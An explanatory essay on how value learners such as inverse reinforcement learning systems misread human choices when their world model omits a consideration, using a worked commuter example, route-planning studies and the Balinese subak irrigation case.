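# Human considerations that an AI's world model cannot represent

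## How a machine infers what a person wants

A value learner is a computer system that estimates a person's goals or preferences from their choices, demonstrations, corrections or speech. For example, a route planner can learn from driving records, and a household robot can learn from its owner pushing its arm. The learner always expresses its estimate in terms of its world model, which is its description of states, causes and outcomes. When a person acts on something the world model leaves out, their choice tends to appear in the estimate as noise, inconsistency or an odd taste.

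Designers turned to inference because writing the goal down proved very hard. In her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) recalls questions from her years with the self-driving company Waymo, such as what counts as passenger comfort and when a car may cross a double line even though the law forbids it. She also worried about a robot told to clean a room containing a house of cards, which hardly anyone would think to mention in the robot's objective. In her account, the field used to pretend that a designer could simply define the reward, and then moved to learning it from people.

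### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system receives a reward, a number that scores each outcome, and searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with recorded behaviour and infers the reward. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), a study of route choice worldwide, traces the idea to Rudolf Kálmán in 1964. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that it is also related to the notion of revealed preference in economics and psychology.

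Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay on the method's pitfalls, list its standard ingredients: a set of states, which are the situations that the person and the surroundings can be in; a set of actions; and a transition function, which gives the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another. For a car, the states are its possible locations and orientations, the actions are the control signals, and the transition function is the physics of driving. In the textbook case the designer supplies all of this, and the learner looks for a reward under which the recorded actions make sense.

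Learners often calculate a state's reward from its features, which are measurable properties that the designer picks, rather than learning a separate reward for every state. The learner estimates a reward weight for each feature, and the reward of a path is the weighted sum of its features. On a driving route, for example, each mile of motorway and each left turn would contribute a fixed amount.

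In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues inferred route preferences from the GPS traces of 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, which covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The model's states were over 300,000 road segments, and 22 features described each path: miles on each type of road, miles in each speed class and lane class, and the number of turns of each kind. On trips held back for testing, the model with learned weights matched at least 90% of the driver's distance 52.98% of the time, compared with 43.12% for a model that always predicted the fastest route.

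The Google study, on a road graph of 200 million states, used a stricter test that required the predicted route to match the driven route exactly. Worldwide, the fastest route matched on about 39% of car trips, the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties on about 43%, and the best learned model's route on about 50%. Travel time therefore explains a good deal of driving, and other features explain somewhat more, but about half the trips still differ somewhere from the best model's prediction. The accuracy figure cannot show how many of these mismatches come from drivers' mistakes and how many from reasons absent from the data.

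Some of the drivers' reasons were certainly missing from the model. Ziebart and colleagues assume that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel and maintenance costs, among other things, but stress is not one of the model's 22 counts. A driver's dread of a particular junction can affect the weights only through properties that the junction shares with others, such as its road type or the sharpness of its turn.

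### The Boltzmann model

People do not always take the best option even by their own lights, so a learner needs some allowance for error. The usual allowance is the Boltzmann model, which assumes that a person chooses an option with probability proportional to the exponential of β times its value:

P(a) = exp(β · V(a)) / Σ exp(β · V(b))

V(a) is the value of option a under the reward weights, and the sum runs over every available option b. When one choice leads to others, V(a) also includes the reward expected afterwards. The rationality parameter β sets how closely choices follow the modelled values. When β is zero, every option is equally likely, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the highest-valued option approaches one. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) describes how several research groups with different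 motives arrived at this distribution.

Take a commuter, invented for the purpose, who has two routes to work. The direct one takes 10 minutes and the other takes 15. The learner's only feature is travel time, and each minute costs an amount w. The direct route then has value −10w, the longer one −15w, and the formula reduces to

P(direct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−5βw))

β and w appear only as a product. Set w to 0.2 and β to 1, and the probability of the direct route is 73%. Set w to 0.05 and β to 4, and it is 73% again. Someone who minds the minutes but chooses carelessly leaves the same record as someone who barely minds them and chooses with care. More trips will not tell the two apart.

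Economists call the formula the logit model, and the same limit applies there. Bierlaire shows in *Choice with multiple alternatives* that data identify only the products of the scale parameter (his name for β) and the weights, so modellers commonly set the scale to 1. The underlying reason, according to Train in *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, is that utility has no natural level or scale. Heiss notes that in the wider family of such models, adding a constant to the value of every option also leaves the choice probabilities unchanged.

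The designer therefore has to fix a scale, and the choice affects how the results read. If β is set to 1, a commuter's erratic choices show up in the weights, and she comes out as a person who hardly cares about time. If the designer instead fixes the weights, say by counting value in minutes so that w is 1, her erratic choices show up in β, and she comes out as a person who cares about time but often fails to act on it. The two versions predict identical behaviour, so it is a mistake to take either as a description of her.

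A learner can still recover the ratios between weights, which is how Ziebart and colleagues could express their learned costs in seconds. A learner with a single feature has no ratios, only one number that combines how much the person minds a minute with how reliably she acts on it.

Ghosal and colleagues separate β from the reward weights by asking a person to pursue a reward that the researchers chose, so that only β is unknown. Much earlier work either left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or set it by hand. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most current Bayesian methods still need the designer to specify β, and leaves inferring it alongside the values to future work.

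Overestimating β, the parameter for how reliably a person chooses what they want, does more damage than underestimating it. Ghosal and colleagues prove that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the person's true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. A learner that assumes a high β therefore treats the mistake as strong evidence about what the person wants.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that, if β is known, Boltzmann behaviour determines the reward except for two kinds of change. One adds bonuses that cancel out over time, and the other moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. But the theorem also takes the decision problem as given, including its states and actions, which is a much larger assumption than a value for β.

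### Explaining a surprising choice

Eventually the person does something that the current weights rank low. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who takes a drug widely known to be ineffective. The patient may have picked up the wrong pill, may falsely believe the drug works, or may have an unusual preference for its side effects. Each explanation supports a different conclusion about what the patient wants, but the observed action is the same in all three.

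Picking the wrong model of the person leads to confident errors. In another example, someone walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the walker has full knowledge can't explain the trip by a false belief that the café is open, so it infers a different preference, perhaps a fondness for walks.

They also ran a simulation in which Alice has nine days to do a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. One of their models allowed for random error but not for procrastination. After six days, it inferred that she almost certainly did not care about the task. When she finished on the final day, the estimate returned to roughly where it had started, because the model now attributed the whole sequence to random error.

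Each of the usual explanations changes a different part of the mathematical problem. β accounts for slips, a false belief replaces the true transition function with the one the person has in mind, and an unusual preference changes the weights. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) extends this into a catalogue of biases, each modelled as a change to a term in the standard equation for computing value. Optimism and the illusion of control distort the transition probabilities, loss aversion reshapes the reward, and short-sightedness alters the discount on the future. The learner's choice among these changes matters because, in the paper's simulations, treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy could do worse than making no inference and keeping the initial guess.

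These edits all leave the lists of states and actions unchanged. A slip is a failure to pick the option that the learner's own features rank highest. A false belief is a wrong probability for an outcome the model already lists. An unusual preference is an unexpected weight on a feature the model already has. Skalse and Abate allow that the transition function may be unknown, but they note in a footnote that one generally has to assume the states and actions are known, since a policy maps states to actions. The designer chooses the states, actions and features before the inference begins, and the inference cannot revise them.

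A fourth possible explanation is that the person acted on something the learner's model has no term for. Steinhardt and Evans describe a similar case, in which a person with more information than the learner assumes can follow an excellent plan and look irrational. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) addresses the problem directly, using the example of a robot arm carrying a cup. The robot's owner pushes the arm down because she wants cups kept close to the table, but the robot's hypothesis space, the set of all preferences and beliefs it can attribute to her, includes nothing about distance to the table.

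Making the robot uncertain about the objective does not help. As Bobu and colleagues explain, even a learner that spreads its probability over many objectives only estimates which one is correct, without checking whether any of them is. (Their remedy, in which the robot estimates β from the pushes, is a way of checking this.) No setting of the weights, the transition probabilities or β can represent "she wants the cup near the table". She or the robot's designer could say this, but the robot would need another feature to represent it.

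If this is just an unusual preference, a richer model would often capture it. The largest model in the Google study has a separate reward parameter for every link from one road segment to the next, 360 million in all, so it can learn much that nobody wrote into the features. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment.

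That result works well for routing, but it describes the drivers incorrectly. They have no special liking for that stretch of road; the map was wrong, and the model recorded the error as a preference. Even a separate parameter for each link would not be enough for every case. A fixed reward on a street can represent a steady liking for it, but not a reason to go there that holds only on some days, unless the model also has a feature for whatever changes.

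Economists have long allowed for such reasons in the same formula. In Train's presentation, the random part of a choice consists of factors the researcher does not observe, and the observed and unobserved factors together fully determine the choice. On that reading, a low β measures the researcher's ignorance and need not reflect any carelessness in the person. The equation is the same under both readings, so a good fit does not favour either. Train's unobserved term is only a placeholder, with a probability distribution but no description of the missing factors.

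### The commuter's fifty trips

Suppose we have a full record of the commuter's 50 trips to work, five a week for ten weeks. A friend of hers lives along the longer route and is at home on Tuesdays.

| | Direct route (10 minutes) | Longer route (15 minutes) | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesdays | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Other weekdays | 39 | 1 | 40 |
| All days | 40 | 10 | 50 |

The learner's model contains only travel time. It doesn't include days of the week, the friend or the value of company, so the learner can't separate the Tuesday trips from the rest. It has to explain the bottom row, where ten of 50 trips were on a route five minutes slower than the other.

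Within that model, a slip means that she intended to save five minutes but took the wrong road, and a false belief means that she expected the longer route to be quicker. An unusual preference can only mean that she likes spending time on the road. All three explanations are wrong for the nine Tuesdays, because she went to see her friend and knew the trip would take longer. The other two exceptions, one Tuesday on the direct route and one other weekday on the longer one, have no stated reason. They can be treated as ordinary slips, which the Boltzmann model allows for.

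## What it means for a consideration to be missing from a model

The commuter values the longer route more on a Tuesday, when her friend is at home, than on a Wednesday. The learner records only travel time, so it describes both trips as "15 minutes".

This is a representational gap. Let φ(s) be the learner's description of a situation s, and let V(s) be the value that the person places on s, counting whatever she expects to follow from it. The learner's model has a gap if there are two situations s and s′ for which

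φ(s) = φ(s′) and V(s) ≠ V(s′)

Every preference the learner can attribute to her is a function of φ, so each of its hypotheses gives the two situations the same value. For the commuter's 50 trips, the best-fitting hypothesis gives the longer route a 20% chance every morning, but she took it on 90% of Tuesdays and 2.5% of other weekdays. The missing consideration is whatever makes the two situations differ in value for her, in this case her friend's company.

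A model can merge situations without being faulty. In Leonard Savage's 1954 terms, a practical model is a "small world" whose states each combine many states of a fully detailed "grand world". The commuter's learner also merges wet and dry mornings, which does no harm if she doesn't mind rain. The same model might suit a neighbour who drives the same roads but knows nobody along them. A gap is therefore a mismatch between a model and a particular person, and nobody can find one by inspecting the model alone.

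The missing item can be a good, a cause or a concept. Company is a good because the commuter values it for its own sake. A cause is missing when the person and the learner have the same goal but the model omits one of the ways to achieve it. Suppose the commuter's car battery goes flat unless she takes a longer drive once a week. She would then take the longer route to keep the car running and get to work on time, but a world model without batteries would represent only the lost minutes.

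A model is missing a concept when it has no way to sort things by it. Bobu and colleagues give the example of a person who guides a robot to handle fragile objects with care, when the robot has no concept of fragility. If a glass cup and a steel one have the same size, weight and position, the robot may represent them identically, even though its owner could explain the difference in a few words.

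### Similar faults

Several other faults can produce the same puzzling record even when no consideration is missing from the model. Suppose first that the commuter's learner includes the hypothesis that she visits someone on Tuesdays, but gives it a probability of one in a thousand. Under this hypothesis, she has a 90% chance of taking the longer route each Tuesday. Under the rival hypothesis, she has a 20% chance of taking it on any day. Each Tuesday on the longer route then multiplies the odds of the visit hypothesis by 4.5, and each Tuesday on the direct route divides them by eight. After nine Tuesdays on the longer route and one on the direct route, the hypothesis has a probability of about 99%. A learner that lacks the hypothesis cannot update it at all, which is why formal theories of unawareness treat not conceiving of something separately from thinking it unlikely.

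A second learner might be able to represent the friend in its model but work from a trip log that omits the dates, which are then hidden context. The learner can represent the right explanation, that she visits someone on some mornings, but it cannot tell the visits from the slips. There is no gap, because φ covers everything the model can describe, whether or not anyone recorded it. Adding dates to the log would help this learner a great deal, but it would not help a learner whose model cannot represent dates.

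The model might also contain the right feature with the wrong weight. If the learner has a term for taking the longer route on a Tuesday, and its weight starts at zero, the record of 50 trips is enough to correct it. Fitting the Boltzmann formula to those trips gives the term a weight equivalent to eight minutes of travel, which more than offsets the longer route's five extra minutes.

But the commuter cares about whether her friend is home, not which day it is. If the friend goes away for a month, Tuesdays when she is home and Tuesdays when she is away have the same description in the model, so the model again can't represent what matters to the commuter.

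The hardest case to classify is a consideration that the model can state only as a long combination of other terms. Suppose a learner's model has terms for calendar dates and road names but not for friends. It could still reproduce the whole record of one person's morning trips with a rule such as "the longer route on the 3rd, the 10th, the 17th, and so on." No two mornings share a date, so by the definition this learner has no gap. Yet it can't add next week's routes to the list until she has made those trips. The definition covers only what a model can express, so a model can have no gap and still be useless for prediction.

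### Options the person never had

A learner can describe every option correctly and still be wrong about which ones the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper buying peanuts. The shop has two packets, and she notices only the expensive one, which has flashy packaging. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

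In the Boltzmann formula, the error is in the sum over available options. If the learner includes an option the person didn't have, it treats her choice as a rejection of that option. Suppose roadworks closed the commuter's direct route every Tuesday. She would have to take the longer route however much she minded the extra minutes, so a learner with the correct list of options would give that route a probability of one and infer nothing about her preferences from the Tuesday trips. If the learner still listed the direct route, it would count those trips as evidence that she hardly minds the delay. The error would be just as large even if travel time were the only thing she cared about.

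Freedman and colleagues ran simulations in four grids, each 20 squares by 20, with patches of lava and a goal. A simulated person chose the best path from one set of options, and a robot interpreted the choice using a different set. The robot had the right features throughout. Freedman and colleagues measured its regret, which is how much worse it performed than a robot that knew the true options. They sorted the errors into five classes, with 24 runs in each.

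The median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong option set often made no difference to what the robot did. The exception was the class in which the best path was only in the robot's set and each set also held paths that the other lacked. Mean regret there was 2.06 and the worst case was 24.7, compared with means of about zero and 0.23 in the two most closely related classes. In the bad cases, the path the person chose was the worst in the robot's set, so the robot inferred that she wanted long walks and more lava when she wanted the opposite.

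When the robot's set contained all of the person's options plus some extras, and both sets contained the best path, the error helped slightly on average. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring towards a large set. But they drew most of the sets at random, which they concede isn't realistic. In one test that was more realistic, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, which forced her through lava, and the robot's regret was 0.67.

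Asking the person helps less here than it does with a gap, where the commuter can name her friend. The shopper can truthfully say she bought the peanuts she saw, but she can't mention a packet she never noticed.

### Teaching risk

A gap can be trivial or cover nearly everything the person cares about. In *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) propose a measure of its size. They imagine a teacher who demonstrates a task to a learner that describes the world using different features. For example, a human driver thinks in terms of road situations, while an autonomous car has only distance sensors and cameras.

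The teacher's reward is a weighted sum of features, with a list of weights w\* scaled to have length one. The learner receives the features only after a matrix A has transformed them. In the simplest case, A keeps some features and drops the others. The teaching risk is

ρ = max ⟨w\*, v⟩, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

Here v is a change in the features, and ⟨w\*, v⟩ is its effect on the teacher's reward. The condition Av = 0 means that the change does not alter the learner's description. The teaching risk is therefore the most reward that can be gained or lost, per unit of change in the features, through changes the learner cannot observe. It is zero when none of the reward lies in directions hidden from the learner, and one when all of it does.

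Haug and colleagues illustrate this with five cells in a row, whose rewards are in the proportions −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The learner can tell only whether it is in the middle cell. That cell has zero reward, so the teaching risk is one. An expert walks to the right-hand end and then steps back and forth between the two best cells. A learner that copies how often the expert visits the middle cell could go left and alternate between the two worst cells, and still match the expert perfectly by its own measure.

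In this case the best demonstration differs from the best behaviour. If the teacher instead steps back and forth between the middle cell and the one to its right, the worst the learner can do while matching her is to alternate between the middle cell and the one to its left, which is much better than settling at the bad end.

They also prove that whenever the teaching risk is above zero, the teacher's optimal behaviour is suboptimal under every reward the learner can state. The commuter's case is simple enough to check by hand. If the learner treats minutes as a cost, the best plan is the direct route every day. If it treats them as a pleasure, the best plan is the longer route every day. Her actual plan, the longer route on Tuesdays only, is best under neither. (A weight of zero makes all plans tie.)

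The proof assumes that the set of achievable feature totals has a smooth boundary. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, that set has corners, and the conclusion can fail at those corners. For example, if the commuter's friend lived on the direct route, the commuter would take that route every day and look perfectly rational to a learner whose model left out the friend.

The size of the teaching risk also depends on the units. If a visit is worth eight minutes and time is measured in minutes, the weights are −1 for each minute and 8 for each visit, and the teaching risk for a learner that records only time is 0.99. If time is measured in hours, the weights are −60 for each hour and 8 for each visit, and the risk falls to 0.13. The commuter still loses eight minutes' worth of value from each missed visit, so a teaching risk is informative only if the features are on comparable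 scales.

If the learner matches the teacher exactly on everything it can observe, its loss of true reward is at most the teaching risk ρ times the distance between their feature totals. Haug and colleagues tested this in grids with 100 features and learners that received random mixtures of them. Performance varied less as teaching risk fell, but many learners with a fairly high risk did well anyway, particularly when distant rewards counted for nearly as much as immediate ones. In that case, a learner needed to know of only one good place, even a remote one, and could walk there.

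A learner can't calculate its own teaching risk, because the formula requires w\*, the weights it is trying to infer. Haug and colleagues instead have the teacher calculate it, since in their setup the teacher knows the true reward and the learner's features. A real teacher would rarely know either so precisely. The commuter could say that her friend matters to her without knowing that the route planner cannot represent friends.

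### A missing cause: rice and pests in Bali

Rice farmers in Bali belong to subaks, associations of roughly a hundred farmers who share a water source. Subaks coordinate their planting through a network of water temples. *Cooperation, Games, and Ecological Feedback* (Lansing and Miller, 2004) describes how representatives of ten subaks on one irrigation system meet once a year at a temple to settle the cropping pattern. Officials promoting modern agriculture in the 1970s regarded this practice as a "rice cult".

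The planting schedule has to balance the risks of water shortage and pests. Galesic explains in *Evolving Centralized Institutions from the Bottom Up* that there may not be enough water if everyone plants at once, but if farmers stagger their planting, pests can move from field to field and always find food. A shared fallow period starves the pests. According to Lansing and Miller, field data show pest losses of around 1% with synchronised harvests and more than 50% with continual cropping.

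Lansing and Miller reduce the problem to two farmers, one upstream and one downstream, who each plant on date A or date B. The upstream farmer always has enough water. If both plant on the same date, the downstream farmer loses a share δ of his crop to drought. If they plant on different dates, each loses a share ρ to pests (not the ρ used for teaching risk). The harvests are as follows, with the upstream farmer's first.

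| | Downstream plants on A | Downstream plants on B |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream plants on A | 1, 1 − δ | 1 − ρ, 1 − ρ |
| Upstream plants on B | 1 − ρ, 1 − ρ | 1, 1 − δ |

When ρ is at least as large as δ, both farmers do best by planting together. With δ at 0.3 and ρ at 0.5, for example, the downstream farmer harvests 0.7 if he plants with his neighbour and 0.5 if he doesn't.

If the pests are removed from the model by setting ρ to zero, the downstream farmer appears to give up 30% of his crop for nothing, since planting on the other date would bring him a full harvest. The upstream farmer's case is a gap in the strict sense. A model that describes his field only by its own seed, fertiliser and water gives the same description whatever date his neighbour chooses, although he loses half his harvest if the neighbour plants on a different date. Lansing and Miller show that he may be willing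 to pass some of his water downstream to persuade his neighbour to plant with him, which would look like generosity or piety in a model without pests.

Leaving out the pests can also reverse a prediction. Suppose δ is 0.4 and ρ is 0.3. The upstream farmer prefers that they plant at the same time and the downstream farmer prefers that they don't, so in equilibrium both choose their dates at random and their combined harvest averages 1.5. If the pest damage ρ rises to 0.5, both prefer to plant at the same time, and their combined harvest increases to 1.6, although the downstream farmer ends up slightly worse off.

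Indonesia's rice policy during the Green Revolution, the campaign to spread high-yielding crop varieties, was something like the pest-free model applied to real fields. The government required Balinese farmers to plant new kinds of rice two or three times a year. By 1977 the new varieties covered 70% of the terraces in south-central Bali, and the temples had lost control of the schedule. District offices soon reported chaos in the water supply and pest outbreaks. Plant breeders supplied a variety that resisted the brown planthopper, but a virus attacked it, and a fungus attacked the next variety. Lansing and Miller report crop losses approaching 100% in some areas.

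Stephen Lansing, an anthropologist studying the temples, tried to explain to officials that the rituals were also a system of ecological management. The officials went ahead with their plan, according to *SBE Nuggets*, a summary by the US National Science Foundation, which funded Lansing. He and the ecologist James Kremer then built a simulation of rainfall, crop growth and the spread of pests in 172 subaks along two rivers. Lansing and Miller report a correlation of about 0.90 between the simulation's predictions and actual yields over two harvests in 1989.

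*Old Ways Restored after 'Experts' Fail*, a 1994 Boston Globe article, describes how the pair compared seven ways of scheduling the subaks, from one common timetable to 172 separate ones, and found that the temples' arrangement was the most efficient. *Relating traditional and academic ecological knowledge* (Ludwig and Poliseli, 2018) explains that the temples divided the subaks into 14 groups, each with its own schedule. In the simulation, a single schedule produced the most water stress and 172 schedules produced the most pest damage, while 14 kept both low.

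The disaster is weaker evidence than it seems, because the authorities changed the seed, fertiliser, pesticides and timetable together. *Comment on Lansing/de Vet's paper* (Hauser-Schäublin, 2012), by an anthropologist critical of Lansing's work, recounts Andrew Vayda's objection that Lansing excluded alternative explanations from the start. Vayda discusses other possible causes of the outbreaks and maintains that the two main insect pests had been much less of a threat before the Green Revolution. The simulation can isolate the effect of the timetable, but its result depends on how much damage the modeller assigns to pests. When Lansing and Miller set that damage low, most of the coordination disappeared.

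The officials could think about pests, since they bought pesticides and commissioned resistant varieties. Their programme left out the link between one farmer's pests and his neighbour's planting date, but they could add it once they accepted it. The Globe article reports that the Asian Development Bank, which had backed the new irrigation works, admitted its error. A learner with a fixed world model could not have added the link and would have had to keep explaining the fallow fields some other way.

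Sources also disagree about whether the farmers could have explained the schedule themselves. According to the Globe article, they had understood the system for centuries, and Ludwig and Poliseli treat the temples as a carefully engineered mechanism. In a summary of later satellite research by the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, farmers learn from experience that neighbouring fields need to flood together.

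But a schedule can work well without anyone understanding why. In another version of the simulation, each subak copied the best-performing of its four nearest neighbours at the end of each year. Within ten simulated years, the subaks settled into patterns that matched the real ones. So we can't tell from the temple schedule's success how much the farmers knew.

Direct questions are better evidence. In 1998, researchers asked 150 farmers in ten subaks whether pests or water shortages were the worse problem. Among 90 farmers in subaks that formed upstream and downstream pairs, those upstream worried more about pests and those downstream more about water, as the two-farmer model predicts. Recordings of meetings also suggest that upstream leaders were more willing to synchronise when they feared pests. Both sources fit the view that farmers could have explained the local reason for leaving fields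 fallow together, which was to keep pests down, but neither suggests that anyone could have explained why there should be 14 groups and not 10 or 20. The survey also came years after Lansing had made the argument public, so it is only indirect evidence of what a farmer would have told an official in 1975.

Hauser-Schäublin and the historian Henk Schulte Nordholt dispute Lansing's picture of democratic farmers' associations, and argue that lords and dynasties took part in managing irrigation. If a lord set the dates, a farmer might have planted on time because he had to, and the lord would have been the one who could explain the schedule.

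### Goods and concepts beyond the harvest

The simulation that vindicated the temples measures their success in rice, water and pests. The Globe article mentions that farmers never abandoned the temple ceremonies, even after they gave up the planting cycles. If the ceremonies had been only a way to set dates, farmers would have had little reason to continue them once the government took over the timetable. Their survival suggests that farmers valued them for something besides the harvest, and that good would be missing from the corrected model as well as the original one.

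Other explanations are possible. Lansing and Miller describe subaks as close communities that punish members who break collective decisions, so a farmer might attend a ceremony to stay on good terms with his neighbours. He might also have expected the old timetable to return. A survey about pests and water can't separate these motives. A more revealing test would be to offer farmers an equally productive schedule unconnected to the temples, and ask whether they would accept it and why. A farmer could easily name devotion to the Goddess of the Lake as his reason, which he couldn't do with the arithmetic of 14 groups.

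Ludwig and Poliseli discuss a related problem with projects that bring local knowledge into conservation science. Indigenous hunters can often monitor an animal population better than anyone else. Their counts fit easily into an ecologist's model, but the spiritual commitments that come with those counts often do not. Ludwig and Poliseli cite the anthropologist Paul Nadasdy's complaint that such projects risk extracting the "scientifically useful" part and marginalising the rest.

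They also observe that a community's ethical and spiritual rules about how to treat a forest can keep pests under control, even if nobody there is trying to explain how the pests spread. Imagine two patches of forest with the same trees and insects, where an obligation to the forest protects only one. An ecological model represents them identically, even though the people who live there treat them differently. The obligation is a concept missing from the model. The villagers could state it if an ecologist asked, although they might never mention pests.

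The ecologist might then discover that the protected patch shelters insects that eat the pests, and add this cause to the model. The model would now predict that people leave the patch alone, but its explanation would be wrong. If a cheap pesticide later controlled the pests instead, the model would predict that people would start cutting down the trees.

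## Why a missing consideration looks like irrationality

A learner that cannot represent the commuter's friend still has to explain her 50 trips, and the Boltzmann formula leaves it little choice of explanation. Count value in minutes, so that w is 1 and β alone measures how closely her choices follow travel time. The direct route is five minutes shorter, so the odds of her taking it are exp(5β) to one. She took it 40 times and the longer route ten times, which makes the odds four to one:

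exp(5β) = 4, so β = ln 4 / 5 = 0.277 per minute

A second learner has a term for Tuesdays as well. It can estimate β from the other weekdays, when she took the direct route 39 times out of 40:

exp(5β) = 39, so β = ln 39 / 5 = 0.733 per minute

On Tuesdays the longer route costs her five minutes and brings a visit worth v minutes. She took it nine times out of ten, so

exp(0.733 × (v − 5)) = 9, and v = 5 + ln 9 / 0.733 = 8 minutes

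The time-only model makes her choices look 2.6 times noisier than they are. It estimates that a route would have to save her 13 minutes before she chose it as reliably as she chooses the direct route on an ordinary Wednesday. The error also affects predictions about trips that have nothing to do with her friend. If she drives to the dentist one Thursday and one of her two routes is five minutes slower, the model gives her a 20% chance of taking the slower route, when the true chance is about 2.5%.

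Suppose the time-only learner drives the car. It ranks the direct route higher every morning and takes it even with a low β, because β describes her mistakes, not the learner's uncertainty about what she wants. It calculates that taking the direct route on all 50 mornings saves her 50 minutes, five for each of her ten long trips. But nine of those trips were visits, and cancelling each one is a net loss to her of three minutes. Only the tenth was a slip, and correcting it saves five minutes, so she ends up 22 minutes worse off overall.

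### Why more data does not help

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis and updates it according to how well the hypothesis predicted each observation. The updated probabilities are called the posterior. If one of the hypotheses is true, the posterior normally settles on it. *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior still ends up confined to a particular set of hypotheses when none of them is true. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proved for a much broader range of models that the posterior gathers around the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth.

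For a true process P and a hypothesis Q, this divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln(P(x) / Q(x))

where the sum runs over everything that could be observed. It is zero if Q matches P exactly, and it is large if Q gives a low probability to things that often happen. It also sets the speed of learning. Each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by some factor, and the average logarithm of that factor is the difference between their divergences.

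The time-only learner might compare two hypotheses: that the commuter takes the longer route on 20% of trips or on 10%, whatever the day. Both are wrong, because she takes it on 90% of Tuesday trips and 2.5% of trips on other days. But the 20% hypothesis fits better, by an average of 0.044 nats per trip. Over 50 trips, that multiplies the odds in its favour by about nine, and over 500 trips with the same pattern, by more than four billion.

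Its estimate of β also becomes more precise with more trips. With a weak prior, the 95% credible interval for β would be about 0.14 to 0.42 after 50 trips and 0.23 to 0.32 after 500. Both intervals exclude 0.733, the value that describes her on an ordinary weekday.

Comparing the time-only model with a richer one would quickly expose the mistake. The record of 50 trips is about 26 million times more probable under the fitted model with a Tuesday term than under the fitted time-only model. The time-only learner can't make that comparison, because Bayes' rule only moves probability between hypotheses the learner already considers.

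Berk points out that the final set can contain several hypotheses and that the posterior may never settle on one of them. For example, a learner might watch tosses of a fair coin but allow only two possibilities, 60% heads or 40% heads. Both are equally far from the truth, so the odds between them fluctuate indefinitely, and the learner will at times be almost certain of one and later almost certain of the other. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which the posterior does converge to a single point even though the model is wrong. Exponential models, including the commuter's formula, behave well in this respect.

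"Closest" means closest in prediction, averaged over the situations in the record. The divergence doesn't measure how far a hypothesis is from what the person values. Depending on how the missing consideration relates to the features the model has, the closest hypothesis may describe the person as careless, as having tastes she doesn't have, or as repeatedly changing her mind.

### Noise

A missing consideration looks like noise when it is unrelated to the modelled features. The two routes take 10 and 15 minutes every day, so travel time doesn't predict when the friend is at home. The visits therefore change the commuter's choices in a way that no weight can capture, and β is the only parameter left to account for them.

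The result can look like real carelessness even when conditions change. If the longer route's delay shrinks from five minutes to two, the time-only learner predicts that she will take it on 36% of trips, and the model that includes Tuesdays predicts 35%. If the delay grows to ten minutes, they predict 6% and 4%. Anyone who checked only these totals would find little wrong with the simpler model. But with a two-minute delay she would take the longer route on 99% of Tuesdays and 19% of other days, so the time-only learner's 36% is well off for any particular morning.

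### A false preference

If the missing consideration correlates with a feature the model represents, the learner tends to attribute its effect to that feature. In a variant of the story, the friend works outdoors and stays home when it rains. The learner's model includes rain but not friends. It rained on ten of the 50 mornings, and the commuter took the longer route on nine of those and on one of the 40 dry ones.

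The arithmetic is the same as before, with rain in place of Tuesdays. The learner concludes that the commuter likes the longer route in wet weather and values it at eight minutes. Its estimate of β is 0.733, so she looks careful and consistent. This model fits the record just as well as one that includes the friend, and more trips of the same kind could not distinguish the two. Their predictions differ only once the friend takes an office job, when the learner keeps sending the commuter the long way whenever it rains. Researchers have seen the same false confidence in experiments with robots. If rain matched the friend's days at home only loosely, the learner would interpret the visits partly as a weaker liking for wet drives and partly as noise.

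Steinhardt and Evans give a starker example. Someone spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could do better, but even a small error in how it links the work to the goal might lower its accuracy below 99%. The learner would then select the first model, which is badly wrong about her motives, and would predict that she would carry on with the boring work even after someone offered her a short cut.

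The paper addresses the objection that a richer record would settle the matter, since a person working towards a goal does the work differently from someone who enjoys it. It calls this objection reasonable but argues that history gives some grounds for caution, because a better account of a mechanism doesn't always produce better predictions. Linguists had good reason to believe that sentences have a tree structure, yet language models built on that idea predicted the next word less well than models that treated text as a simple sequence.

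### Inconsistency

When the missing consideration changes over time, the person seems to contradict herself. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* (Story, Moutoussis and Dolan, 2016) describes a lawyer who is paid by the hour on weekdays. At lunch she can queue for a good meal at a café or buy a duller one straight away. On weekdays she buys the duller meal because she would lose paid work by queuing, and at weekends she queues. To a learner that records only the meals and the waiting times, she seems to choose inconsistently between the same two options.

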